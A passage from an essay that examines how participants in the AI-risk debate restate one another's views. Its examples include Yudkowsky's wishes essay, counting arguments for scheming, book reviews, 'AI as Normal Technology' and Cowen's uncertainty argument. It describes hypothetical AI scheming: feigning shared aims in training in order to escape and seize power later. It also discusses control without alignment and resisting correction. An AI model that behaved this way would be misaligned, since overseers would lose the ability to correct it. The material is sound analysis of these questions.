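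Much of the dispute was about Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines a machine that grants wishes literally. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far away from it. The building explodes and throws her body far away. You could also ask for her to be alive, and then uninjured, but you would always leave something out. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

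Someone could take this essay as support for any of these claims about AI:

- An AI wouldn't know what people value.
- People couldn't produce a usable description of what they value.
- An AI that knew what people value still wouldn't want it.

GPT-4 is strong evidence against the claim about knowledge, and Barnett said it is also evidence against the claim about description. If you describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask how good it is, it usually gives roughly the answer an ordinary person would. So people now have something close to a written-down version of human values, which he thinks MIRI had expected to be very hard to get. He accepted that knowing what people value is different from wanting it.

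Yudkowsky denied the claim about knowledge, replying that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of, and that the difference between knowing and wanting was central to his thinking. In May 2024 he added a note to the old essay saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the example was about how complicated human values are, not about an AI, and that this complexity matters because of what an AI would have to *want*.

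Barnett answered that he had never attributed the claim about knowledge to MIRI. He put a note at the top of his post, "I’m not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn’t understand human values," and asked readers to remember that above all. He also referred them to a summary by a reader called Linch. By then other people kept misstating Barnett's own position, and Linch's summary roughly met the endorsement standard because Barnett largely agreed with it.

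So Yudkowsky had rejected a claim that Barnett didn't make, and people still disagreed about Barnett's actual claim. One sympathetic reader thought Barnett was right that opinions had changed. This reader wrote that in 2007 "we" thought nobody could safely extract even an approximate version of human values, because only a superintelligence could do it and a superintelligence would kill us. By 2023, the reader said, language models had done it. The reader chose "we" over "MIRI" because the commenters had become defensive.

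Others thought Barnett had exaggerated the importance of describing human values. In a related discussion, somebody called the plan of writing all of human values into an AI a small part of the case for danger. The main part was about the difficulty of keeping a more limited AI willing to let people correct it. Another objection was that an approximate description isn't good enough for a very powerful system. A description of human values that is right about 99% of ordinary situations is fine for giving advice. But a system that searches billions of unusual plans for the one with the highest score may well choose a plan that scores highly only because the description is wrong about it.

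The endorsement standard is awkward to apply here because Barnett was making a claim about the past. Yudkowsky knows better than anyone what he meant in 2007, but other people can read what he wrote, and they don't always agree about it. Years after Bensinger wrote the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, readers were still arguing over whether it was about an AI that ignores your instructions or one that follows them too exactly. One reader, when told that the essay meant the second, called the title misleading.

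The cruder claim that MIRI expected AI not to understand people is a misreading. Barnett's restatement is a reasonable reading of one part of the old argument, but he gives that part more weight than the holders do, and they didn't endorse it. His version is also weaker than the position they defend now, because GPT-4 is evidence against it but hardly affects the claim that an AI wouldn't want what people want. But he wanted to know whether one of their earlier claims had turned out to be wrong, not to find their best argument. Whether the view is typical matters little here, because he named the three people he meant.

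People can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand what a claim rules out. In one discussion, someone imagined a robot, built between 2024 and 2029, that cleans a room to its owner's satisfaction, doesn't break any vases, and lets people switch it off. This person thought such a robot would solve a substantial part of the alignment problem as a 2019 blog post had described it, and doubted that everyone would admit this. If people who hold the position say in advance what the robot would prove, nobody has to reinterpret the post later.

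### The counting argument for scheming AI

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized an argument they could quote, from a report on scheming by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. Scheming means that an AI pretends to share our aims while planning to escape and gain power. Belrose and Pope argued against what they called a central reason to expect it.

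According to the argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training in order to survive and pursue that goal later. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to behave equally well. So there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope objected that this treats all the possible goals as equally likely. Suppose there are *S* goals that would make an AI a schemer and *N* that wouldn't, and that training makes each goal of the second type *w* times as likely as each goal of the first. Then

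P(schemer) = *S* / (*S* + *wN*).

Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals for every harmless one. If training doesn't favour either type (*w* = 1), the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. If training favours each harmless goal by a factor of 3,000 (*w* = 3,000), the chance is 25%, and if *w* is 100,000, it is about 1%. So we can learn very little from counting goals without an estimate of *w*, which the counting argument doesn't supply.

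Their main evidence was that a similar argument gives the wrong answer about ordinary neural networks. There are far more ways to fit the training examples and fail on new ones than to fit them and succeed, so a counting argument predicts that networks will memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. In practice, they usually do well on new examples.

Carlsmith said he was excited that people were digging into these arguments, and that it would be very good news if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus. But he pointed out that his report also contains other arguments, including some about how a model's goals develop step by step during training. He had also given a looser version of the counting argument, called "hazy" to distinguish it from the "strict" one above. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should give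 the possibility substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. He estimated a roughly 25% chance of scheming if companies use standard methods to train AI systems that have goals and are capable of scheming. With the invented numbers above, this would mean he thinks training strongly favours the harmless goals.

Belrose and Pope had also answered the hazy version, with a hazy argument that networks will memorise their examples. Another reader replied that networks avoid this partly because researchers worked hard to find ways to prevent it. Nobody has found equivalent methods for scheming yet, and anyone without them should still expect trouble. The question is then whether people will get several attempts, as they did with memorising, or only one, as Yudkowsky thinks.

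Some defenders of a more technical version said that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of internal settings, and many more combinations of settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. An argument that counts settings instead of behaviours doesn't predict that networks will memorise. Whether it predicts scheming depends on whether scheming is simple in this sense, which people still dispute. This version is better than the strict one, and attacking the strict one doesn't refute it.

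Belrose and Pope used Carlsmith's own words and answered both versions of his argument, so the replies don't show that they made up the position they criticized. But Carlsmith gave scheming a probability well below one half, so a reader who knows only the strict version would get his conclusion wrong. Belrose and Pope also left out the arguments about how goals develop, so they didn't present the best case for scheming. And "AI doom" in their title covers more than scheming, since an AI might cause a catastrophe without scheming, perhaps by openly pursuing a goal that nobody checked.

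They did choose a common argument. The alignment researcher turntrout, who wrote a memo inspired by a draft of their post, also describes counting arguments as prominent, and worries that people are asking politicians in Washington for policies based partly on unsound arguments like these.

A page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why an AI would steer towards anything other than what it was trained to steer towards: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This is related to the counting argument, but it is about AI getting the wrong goals, whether or not it hides them. A critic of the page pointed to an experiment in which an AI was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. This shows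 that an AI can learn the wrong goal from ambiguous training, as the page claims, but moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels largely fixed the problem.

### What reviewers made of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis, but reviewers still restated it in very different ways. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Neil Chilson disagrees in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, as does the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the rest for years. Barnett and colleagues replied to the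 book because they thought it came closest to a standard case for AI doom.

| Review | The thesis, restated | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | If companies train future AIs much as they train today's, the AIs will have alien preferences and, once they are more powerful than us, will kill everyone as a side effect | Nothing important |
| Bentham's Bulldog | If anyone builds AI, everyone will die | The AI need not be superhuman |
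| The Argument | A superintelligent AI could destroy us if it wanted to; it almost surely will want something that destroys us as a side effect; all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed | The single claim becomes three premises |
| Reason | AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, and they will inevitably kill everyone | There is no "if" |

Barnett and colleagues reject Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis but state it very accurately. They keep the condition about training methods, and they say that everyone dies as a side effect, not because AI hates us. They then say that Yudkowsky and Soares have no evidence and rely on an analogy with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably dispute this, but it is a criticism of the thesis, and a reader can easily separate it from the restatement.

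Bentham's Bulldog's version is probably careless shorthand, since his 2.6% estimate was about superintelligent agents and his full review makes clear that Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect an ordinary chatbot to kill everyone. But someone who quotes only the shorter sentence can seem to refute the book easily, because companies have already built plenty of AI without killing everyone.

Chilson's version is a misreading. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which would be pointless if research were bound to produce it. Shapira recalls Yudkowsky saying something like "if everybody woke up tomorrow and decided to live," they still could. Chilson's second "inevitably," that superintelligence would kill everyone, is closer to their view, though they don't claim complete certainty about that either. They bear some of the blame for the misreading,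 because although the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an "if," it has no "probably," and they told readers they didn't mean it as hyperbole.

The Argument's reviewer also attributes to the book two premises that, in the reviewer's opinion, Yudkowsky and Soares assume throughout but barely defend. Stating hidden premises helps readers see where an argument might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares may well reject these two, but that wouldn't make the review misleading. The reviewer presents the attribution as something the review "will argue" and tells readers which premises come from the book and which are the reviewer's own reconstruction.

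Max Harms has defended the book's thesis against Bentham's Bulldog, and Bensinger has defended it against the philosopher William MacAskill, who had complained that the argument wasn't different enough from older versions, given how much machine learning had changed. MacAskill answered Bensinger in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "I think you do misunderstand my views." He admitted that he had worded one sentence badly, and that readers who didn't know his wider views might have missed how worried he is. He said it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down in the future. Bensinger had got MacAskill's position wrong while defending the book's, as several other readers had already told him.

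People worried about AI also disagree about the book. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that a reader called Buck liked the first two sections far more than he expected and considered them the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. But he thinks the authors ignore critical counterarguments, mostly about how the world will change before anyone builds superintelligence, which might affect whether everyone dies. He would tell people to skip the third section. According to *The statement “IABIED” is true*, critics often treat three questions as one: whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether governments should shut AI development down as it proposes. Its author thinks the title could be true even if most of the book is wrong.

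Refuting the book's arguments doesn't refute everyone who accepts its title, and showing that the shutdown is a bad idea doesn't refute Buck's favourite sections. A restatement of "the view in the book" is therefore unlikely to be typical of what concerned people in general believe. By the strength standard, none of the four restatements argues for the thesis better than the authors did. The Argument's comes closest because it is the easiest to check.

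### How "if" became "inevitably"

In none of these cases did a stronger version of an argument become common without anyone holding it. Amodei holds the moderate version that he proposed, and the hazy counting argument was Carlsmith's own. There may be nobody who holds the steelman of Amodei, but it appeared in a comment thread and doesn't seem to have spread.

Some claims did become bolder as they travelled. The word "inevitably" is the clearest example:

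1. MIRI writes that extinction is the default outcome *if governments don't halt development*.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares shorten their thesis for a book title, which keeps "if" but leaves out the methods.
3. Amodei, without naming anyone, describes a camp that thinks doom is inevitable.
4. Chilson, a few weeks later, names Yudkowsky and Soares and attributes two inevitabilities to them.

These texts don't show that anyone copied the word. Chilson could have got it from the title alone, and Amodei says he was thinking of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024, before the book. Perhaps some people on social media said that doom was inevitable, but Amodei doesn't quote them, and the people who answered him don't believe it. The claim got easier to attack at each step, so this isn't drift in the sense used here, which makes a position easier to defend.

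The counting argument changed in a similar way. Carlsmith's version includes the qualifier "other things equal" and concerns whether an AI would scheme. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a more general version, about whether a superintelligence would want to kill us. In that version, only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with our survival, so we should expect to miss them *absent a good reason* to think that training aims for them. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this reasoning to a creationist's claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found one at random.

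The comparison with creationists is fair when applied to someone who only counts the possible goals. But creationists ignore natural selection, and Carlsmith's phrase allows for its equivalent in AI, which is training. To use the comparison against him, a critic would have to show that he ignored training, and most of his report is about what training does.

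## Restatements that sceptics of AI risk rejected

People who restated the case for AI catastrophe often turned "probably" into "inevitably." Sceptics complain instead that when they say change will be slow, or that nobody can predict it, critics report them as saying that nothing will go wrong.

### What "normal" means in "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is something like a new species that will decide its own future. "Normal technology" is their description of today's AI, their prediction about the foreseeable future and their advice on how to treat it, so critics who dispute "normal" should specify which of the three they reject.

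The prediction of slow change rests on the time between inventing an AI method and people using it widely. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further when mistakes could do serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of real cases. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

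Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can stay in control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but think we can avoid giving AI systems dangerous amounts of power. They propose methods such as audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shutdowns, which they think need neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research might tell us.

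The word "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* misled people. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, predicted it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation." In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a reader said the phrase suggested smartphones, apps and autocorrect.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected several misreadings of their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also told readers, "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics." They are sceptics in the sense used here, because they reject the argument for AI catastrophe, but someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to transform the economy.

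They also found that interest in their essay had surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, which they thought strange. They expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities keep advancing quickly, so their view doesn't depend on whether a new model is weak or a breakthrough. Someone who thinks they are predicting that AI will stop improving will look for evidence in test scores, but the evidence that matters is how much people use AI and what for.

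Some later writers avoided these mistakes. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, begins by saying that Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim AI was boring or unimportant, and places AI with electricity, the car and the internet. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This may explain its appeal to some readers, but it doesn't restate anyone's reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor report a different explanation from heads of AI strategy at companies, who said the essay matched what they were already seeing.

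### Did they weaken their own claim?

Narayanan and Kapoor briefly restate their thesis in their guide. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so people have many chances to shape what happens. They also argue that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They call this a "very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological.

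The restatement that AI risks arise mostly from deployment is weaker than the position in "AI as Normal Technology". In that essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Someone could accept the restatement and reject both predictions. They could also doubt that control will be easy, which Narayanan and Kapoor still believe.

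So it matters which text a critic restates. The holders are the authority on what they now consider the core of their position, but a critic who disputes their forecasting prediction isn't attacking a strawman, because the holders made that prediction and defended it again in the guide. The critic would be unfair only in claiming that refuting it refutes everything else.

The restated core is also less tautological than it sounds. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research inside a company may think the company's internal use of its models is the dangerous kind of deployment, and that outsiders will have very few chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that contradictory worldviews can each seem obvious to the people who hold them.

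### How the AI 2027 team restated it

Scott Alexander and his colleagues answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 scenario, and it expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years. They argued against six theses, which compare with Narayanan and Kapoor's own statements like this:

| AI Futures Project's version | What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote | Match |
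|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will be slow to diffuse | Major economic and social effects will take decades | Good |
| There are strict speed limits to AI progress | Using AI is slow even if methods improve arbitrarily fast; methods probably have limits too | Partial |
| Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible | It is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" | Good |
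| Control without alignment is enough | Control without alignment is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard | Good |
| We can set "speculative" risks aside | Catastrophic misalignment is the most speculative risk; governments should build resilience | Partial |
| We shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate | It isn't useful to imagine the world beyond a certain point | Partial |

The list is quite fair for an opponent's work, and Alexander and his colleagues quote long passages that let readers check it. Most of the problems are in their discussion of the theses. They describe Narayanan and Kapoor as thinking that people will be so worried about safety that they may take decades to use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor gave safety as the reason for slow adoption only in high-stakes uses. For other uses, they argued that people are slow to change their habits and that much of what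 a company knows isn't written down.

They also write that control might work indefinitely in the other side's scenario, "where AI remains minimally-intelligent and unagentic." But Narayanan and Kapoor had described a world with AI far more advanced than today's. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, who had read an interview with Narayanan, correctly noted that he didn't seem to expect AI to stay narrow forever, only to become general more slowly than others think, and after a lot of use in the real world.

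Another misreading was about human ability. Alexander and his colleagues argued that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters, so AI could probably do better. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had already rejected the idea of a biological limit. They claimed that trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the available information, and that extra computing power helps less with forecasting than with chess.

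After this reply, a restater should still ask them whether the tools that people may use include advanced AI. If so, AI can hardly beat people who use AI, and the prediction is nearly true by definition. If the tools must be simple, the prediction is much bolder. They wrote "simple automated tools" in their original essay, but they also say that advances in AI will often improve the human side of the comparison.

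Alexander and the rest of the AI 2027 team handled the missing timeline better. Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't said when their framework might stop applying, but had compared the situation with the early Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have foreseen electricity. Alexander's team took this to suggest 50 to 100 years, and wrote that it was "our guess at their position, not a real estimate they've made." Narayanan and Kapoor later said they expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This answers a slightly different question, but the guess seems reasonable.

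Narayanan and Kapoor called the response a good-faith effort that "mostly talks past us," because it got their cruxes wrong. The AI 2027 team thought the main disagreement was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, since they think better design can't remove limits in the outside world. But they added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. If that is right, recursive self-improvement is at least a partial crux for them, and Alexander was more accurate than their reply suggests.

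The response therefore fails the endorsement standard, though the holders would accept several of its headings. It also isn't the strongest version of their argument, because an AI that stays unintelligent is much less plausible than a capable AI that people keep under control. Typicality matters less here because the response names its targets. It would matter more in a description of everybody who likes the essay, since Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and that the economic one has resonated particularly strongly with readers. Many of their supporters may accept only one of the two.

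Alexander and his colleagues made the same complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, who had warned that limiting the spread of powerful AI models would concentrate the market and that fostering open-source AI would help with ordinary risks. They called this a strawman, saying that few or no safety groups want to ban open-source AI while leaving the big companies alone. They still described the other team as "maybe 75% allies."

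### The text both sides wrote

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint piece by the two camps. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen represented AI 2027. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, drafted it from conversations with the others, who rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it reflected their views. It began at a two-day workshop in July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

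They agree on eleven points. One is that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI," which they define as systems that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Another is that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would have failed in that case.

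This restatement is useful because it shows that the two sides agree about what strong AGI would mean but not about whether it is coming. Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030, Lifland 2035 and Larsen 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will produce strong AGI in a lab by making today's models bigger, because it would have to learn from contact with the real world, which would limit its speed.

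Both teams think that AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing tests, but may still sometimes fail to book a flight as late as 2029. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. But Kokotajlo's team thinks control will fail without alignment once AI is much more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods of control to provide much of the safety.

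The joint text meets the endorsement standard about as well as a text can, at least for the people who wrote it. It is weak by the strength standard because it mostly reports their beliefs and gives few arguments. It also isn't evidence of what other sceptics or concerned people think.

Someone could also misuse it by quoting only the headings. "Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology" sounds as if the AI 2027 team had changed sides, but in a footnote they say that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as it gets close to strong AGI. "AI will be (at least) as big a deal as the internet" is compatible with both worldviews, so readers learn nothing about the dispute from it unless they read the paragraphs beneath it.

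### Tyler Cowen and the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy"

The economist Tyler Cowen made a different sceptical argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on his blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He wrote that most living Americans have known only a safe country and slow technological change, and that AI will end the slow change. He argued that nobody can predict AI's effects, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses could predict theirs.

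He concluded that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to claims that AI will probably kill us, and that every specific scenario is unlikely. He thought that arguing about the details makes people too pessimistic, because describing how everything could be destroyed is much easier than describing how it could keep working.

Cowen then raised an objection to his own argument, asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain it could land safely. He answered that we can't stay on the ground because the old stability is ending anyway, so the question is whether we get something in return. He thought we would, because AI could help with other existential risks and extend American dominance. He also saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down. He supported work on alignment and had funded some.

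Alexander soon replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduced Cowen's argument to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, and "Therefore, it'll be fine." He quoted Cowen on the printing press, the illusion of predictability and taking the plunge, but he didn't quote Cowen's answer to the plane objection or the benefits Cowen listed.

He did look for a stronger version, and said he was having trouble finding one. He tried three:

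- **Things rarely kill humanity, so we should assume that AI won't.** Alexander replied that the answer depends on what you count. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared without killing everyone, but when a more intelligent human species has evolved, it has wiped out its predecessor.
- **Many outcomes are possible, and extinction is only one of them.** He imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We could list dozens of things the aliens might want, but making the list longer wouldn't make us safer.
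- **Without proof of a danger, we should treat the chance as zero.** He pointed out that early in the Covid pandemic people said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These are good replies, but none of the three arguments they answer is Cowen's argument about the plane. "It'll be fine" also misstates his conclusion. He expected a lot of bad disruption but thought the good would considerably outweigh it, and he was comparing going ahead with the alternatives.

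The comparison can be put in numbers. Suppose, as in Petra's table, that everyone dying is a loss of 100. Suppose also that holding AI back would mean giving up benefits worth 5, and would still leave a 2% chance of extinction from other causes that AI might have prevented. If the total chance of extinction when we go ahead is *r*, going ahead is better when

100 × (*r* − 0.02) < 5,

which means when *r* is below 7%. Alexander's own estimate was 33%, so he should hold back on these figures. Someone who thinks the risk is 3% should go ahead.

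The missing part makes the argument stronger, because holding back has drawbacks and risks of its own, but the argument still needs an estimate of *r*. If Cowen is too uncertain to say whether *r* is 3% or 33%, his comparison doesn't justify going ahead either. Alexander was right to ask what number "distant possibility" stood for. The plane objection also still applies in a weaker form, since a passenger who has to leave can ask which plane is safer.

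Cowen's answer, if he has one, is probably that fire and the printing press turned out well. That is close to Alexander's argument about base rates, which might have been the best place to start if he had also mentioned what is lost by holding back.

Another reader, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, objected more precisely that Cowen had used the difficulty of predicting a technology's long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about its immediate effects. Engineers can say that a particular reactor design might melt down without predicting the future of nuclear power. Cowen had conceded in his post that we can predict the short term, though imperfectly. This restatement uses his own distinction, so he would have to answer it or withdraw the concession.

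Cowen's later remarks are also narrower than "it'll be fine." In May, Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, reposted the show's summary of his position. According to the summary, the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. Someone can say all this and still think the risk is several per cent. His objection may be that the case isn't good enough to justify the policies people want.

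Alexander's version probably fails the endorsement standard, judging by what Cowen wrote before and after it. It also fails the strength standard, though Alexander told readers that he had tried to find a stronger version and couldn't. It may be typical of an argument that some other people make. Alexander says people used that argument for years about when AI would arrive. Anyone who argues from "we can't know" to "we needn't worry" commits the fallacy.

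But a critic who has named a fallacy may start to see it in arguments that don't commit it. In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and his colleagues warned against acting as if a situation were certainly safe just because we are very uncertain about it. Narayanan and Kapoor had made reducing uncertainty a main policy goal and recommended defences that would help if AI turned out to be dangerous. Those recommendations may be too weak, but making them isn't acting as if AI were certainly safe.

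The same reply contains Cowen's much better restatement of the views of people who distrust predictions. In a column in March 2020, he described "base-raters," who doubted that the new coronavirus would become a disaster. They think the world is hard to model and that trends don't stay stable for long, and they trust experience more than mathematical arguments. Cowen leaned towards the worriers in that case, but his description would have been a good starting point for restating his own view of AI three years later.

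### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People who restate the distraction argument often reduce it to the claim that attention to extinction takes attention away from biased or exploitative AI. That version is easy to attack. In an Astral Codex Ten discussion of the economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, one commenter pointed out that people who talk about one problem usually care about others too.

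Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that too few researchers work on present harms. They say that papers on topics like bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences. Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 people there worked on responsible AI, while Alexander and his colleagues estimate that companies worldwide employ about 125 alignment researchers. That estimate is a rough projection from 2022, and neither figure measures how legislators or journalists spend their time. But the numbers weigh against the claim that extinction has taken over the research.

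The same Astral Codex Ten commenter offered a steelman that compares studying extinction risk to studying how to treat trauma in people waking from cryogenic sleep while soldiers with the same condition go without care. The complaint is that the sleepers' problem is fictional, or belongs to a very different world, while a similar problem exists now and gets too little attention. This version is better because it explains why extinction in particular is the wrong thing to study. But it depends on the claim that the risk is fictional, which is what the two sides disagree about.

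Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the risk being fictional. They rank inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power above catastrophe if AI is a normal technology, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. They add that some measures against an uncontrollable AI would make these harms worse. For example, allowing only a few trusted companies to build powerful AI may make the technology easier to control, but it also gives those companies more power, a problem that more funding for research on bias wouldn't solve.

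Critics who put present harms first often also make a point about responsibility. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied in March 2023 to an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They wrote that AI's harms follow from the acts of the people and companies that deploy it, and objected to steering the discussion towards imagined digital minds. On this view, talk of rogue AI is dangerous because it makes companies' decisions look like something the technology does by itself.

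A restater can find out which sceptical position someone holds by asking what would satisfy them. Someone who worries that AI risk draws attention away from present harms would be content if the press covered those harms more. Someone who thinks the risk is fictional would want evidence that it's real. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a safety policy that didn't concentrate power, and Gebru and Bender would want to know which company is accountable and for what.

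The cryogenic version is stronger than the simple one, but Gebru and Bender probably wouldn't endorse it because it leaves out responsibility. It is hard to say how typical any version is without a survey of the people who use the word "distraction." The version about concentrating power looks like the strongest, and the people who make that argument can state it themselves.

### Yann LeCun's two reasons

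People concerned about AI risk are more likely to quote Yann LeCun than any other sceptic. In a footnote, Dario Amodei attributed to him the view that AI cannot take over because companies train it to do what people ask.

LeCun's published reasons are different. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They wrote that humans have such desires because evolution gave them survival instincts, and that AI didn't evolve that way. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed building in an AI's basic drives so that learning can't change them, to keep the AI from drifting into bad behaviour.

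So Amodei got the direction of LeCun's conclusion right but replaced the reason, which changes what would refute the argument. A trained model that disobeys its makers undermines the claim that training makes AI obedient, but LeCun can reply that the model lacked the built-in drives he recommends. A critic of his design has to show that engineers couldn't write down safe drives, or that instrumental convergence would lead even a system with harmless drives to seek power.

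That last objection also answers LeCun's point about evolution, since it doesn't assume that the AI wants to dominate anyone. But a critic who says that LeCun "forgot" the objection restates his position weakly. LeCun replies that engineers can include safeguards among an AI's goals, and the disagreement is about how reliable those safeguards would be.

Amodei's version fails the strength standard, and LeCun probably would not accept it as his reason. It isn't typical of sceptics either. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that training models to refuse harmful requests is too brittle to be the main defence.

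### Do sceptics need steelmen more than concerned people do?

A commenter on Rob Bensinger's post against steelmanning suggested that sceptics may have useful insights but express them in ways that seem naive to a specialist. The commenter cited *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell. The essay argues that people who find the first few arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop reading, so those who know the subject best are disproportionately people who were convinced.

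Here is an invented example of how strong this effect can be. A thousand people start a book about AI risk with four chapters, and each chapter convinces 60% of the people who read it. Everyone else gives up there. That leaves

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 216

people who read the last chapter, and about 130 who are convinced by the whole book. Among people who have read everything, 60% agree with it. If all thousand had been made to finish, and reacted to the chapters in the same way, only 13% would have been convinced by all four chapters.

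Even if most people who have studied the arguments accept them, that is weak evidence that the arguments are good, because people who find them unconvincing may stop reading. It isn't evidence that the arguments are bad, since excellent arguments would also lose some readers. A concerned person who knows this has a reason to look for the best form of a sceptic's objection instead of dismissing it because the sceptic hasn't read far enough.

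Improving a sceptic's argument for them is open to the charge of condescension, because it treats the sceptic's view as what someone thinks before doing the reading and leaves the improvement to people who have done it. Their idea of a good objection comes from the literature that convinced them, so they may turn an unfamiliar objection into a familiar one. Narayanan and Kapoor say the AI 2027 team often asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and considers it a deficiency that they have no scenario to offer. They think writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other side's worldview. An opponent who wrote one to strengthen their case would be adding something they deliberately left out.

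The sceptics above had not simply stopped reading. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in 8 to 10 moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them, and they left counterarguments out of their essay because answering them all would have made it several times longer. Cowen refused to go through the arguments in detail, but this was part of his position. He thinks well-read people are worried because the arguing itself makes them pessimistic. This differs from Trammell's effect, which selects people who already found the arguments convincing, because Cowen's effect changes the people who stay. A steelman that excused Cowen for not having read enough would leave out this part of his view.

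The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study barely changed their minds, which is some evidence that reading more wouldn't persuade many sceptics. A large shift would have made it easier to believe that sceptics are mostly people who gave up reading early.

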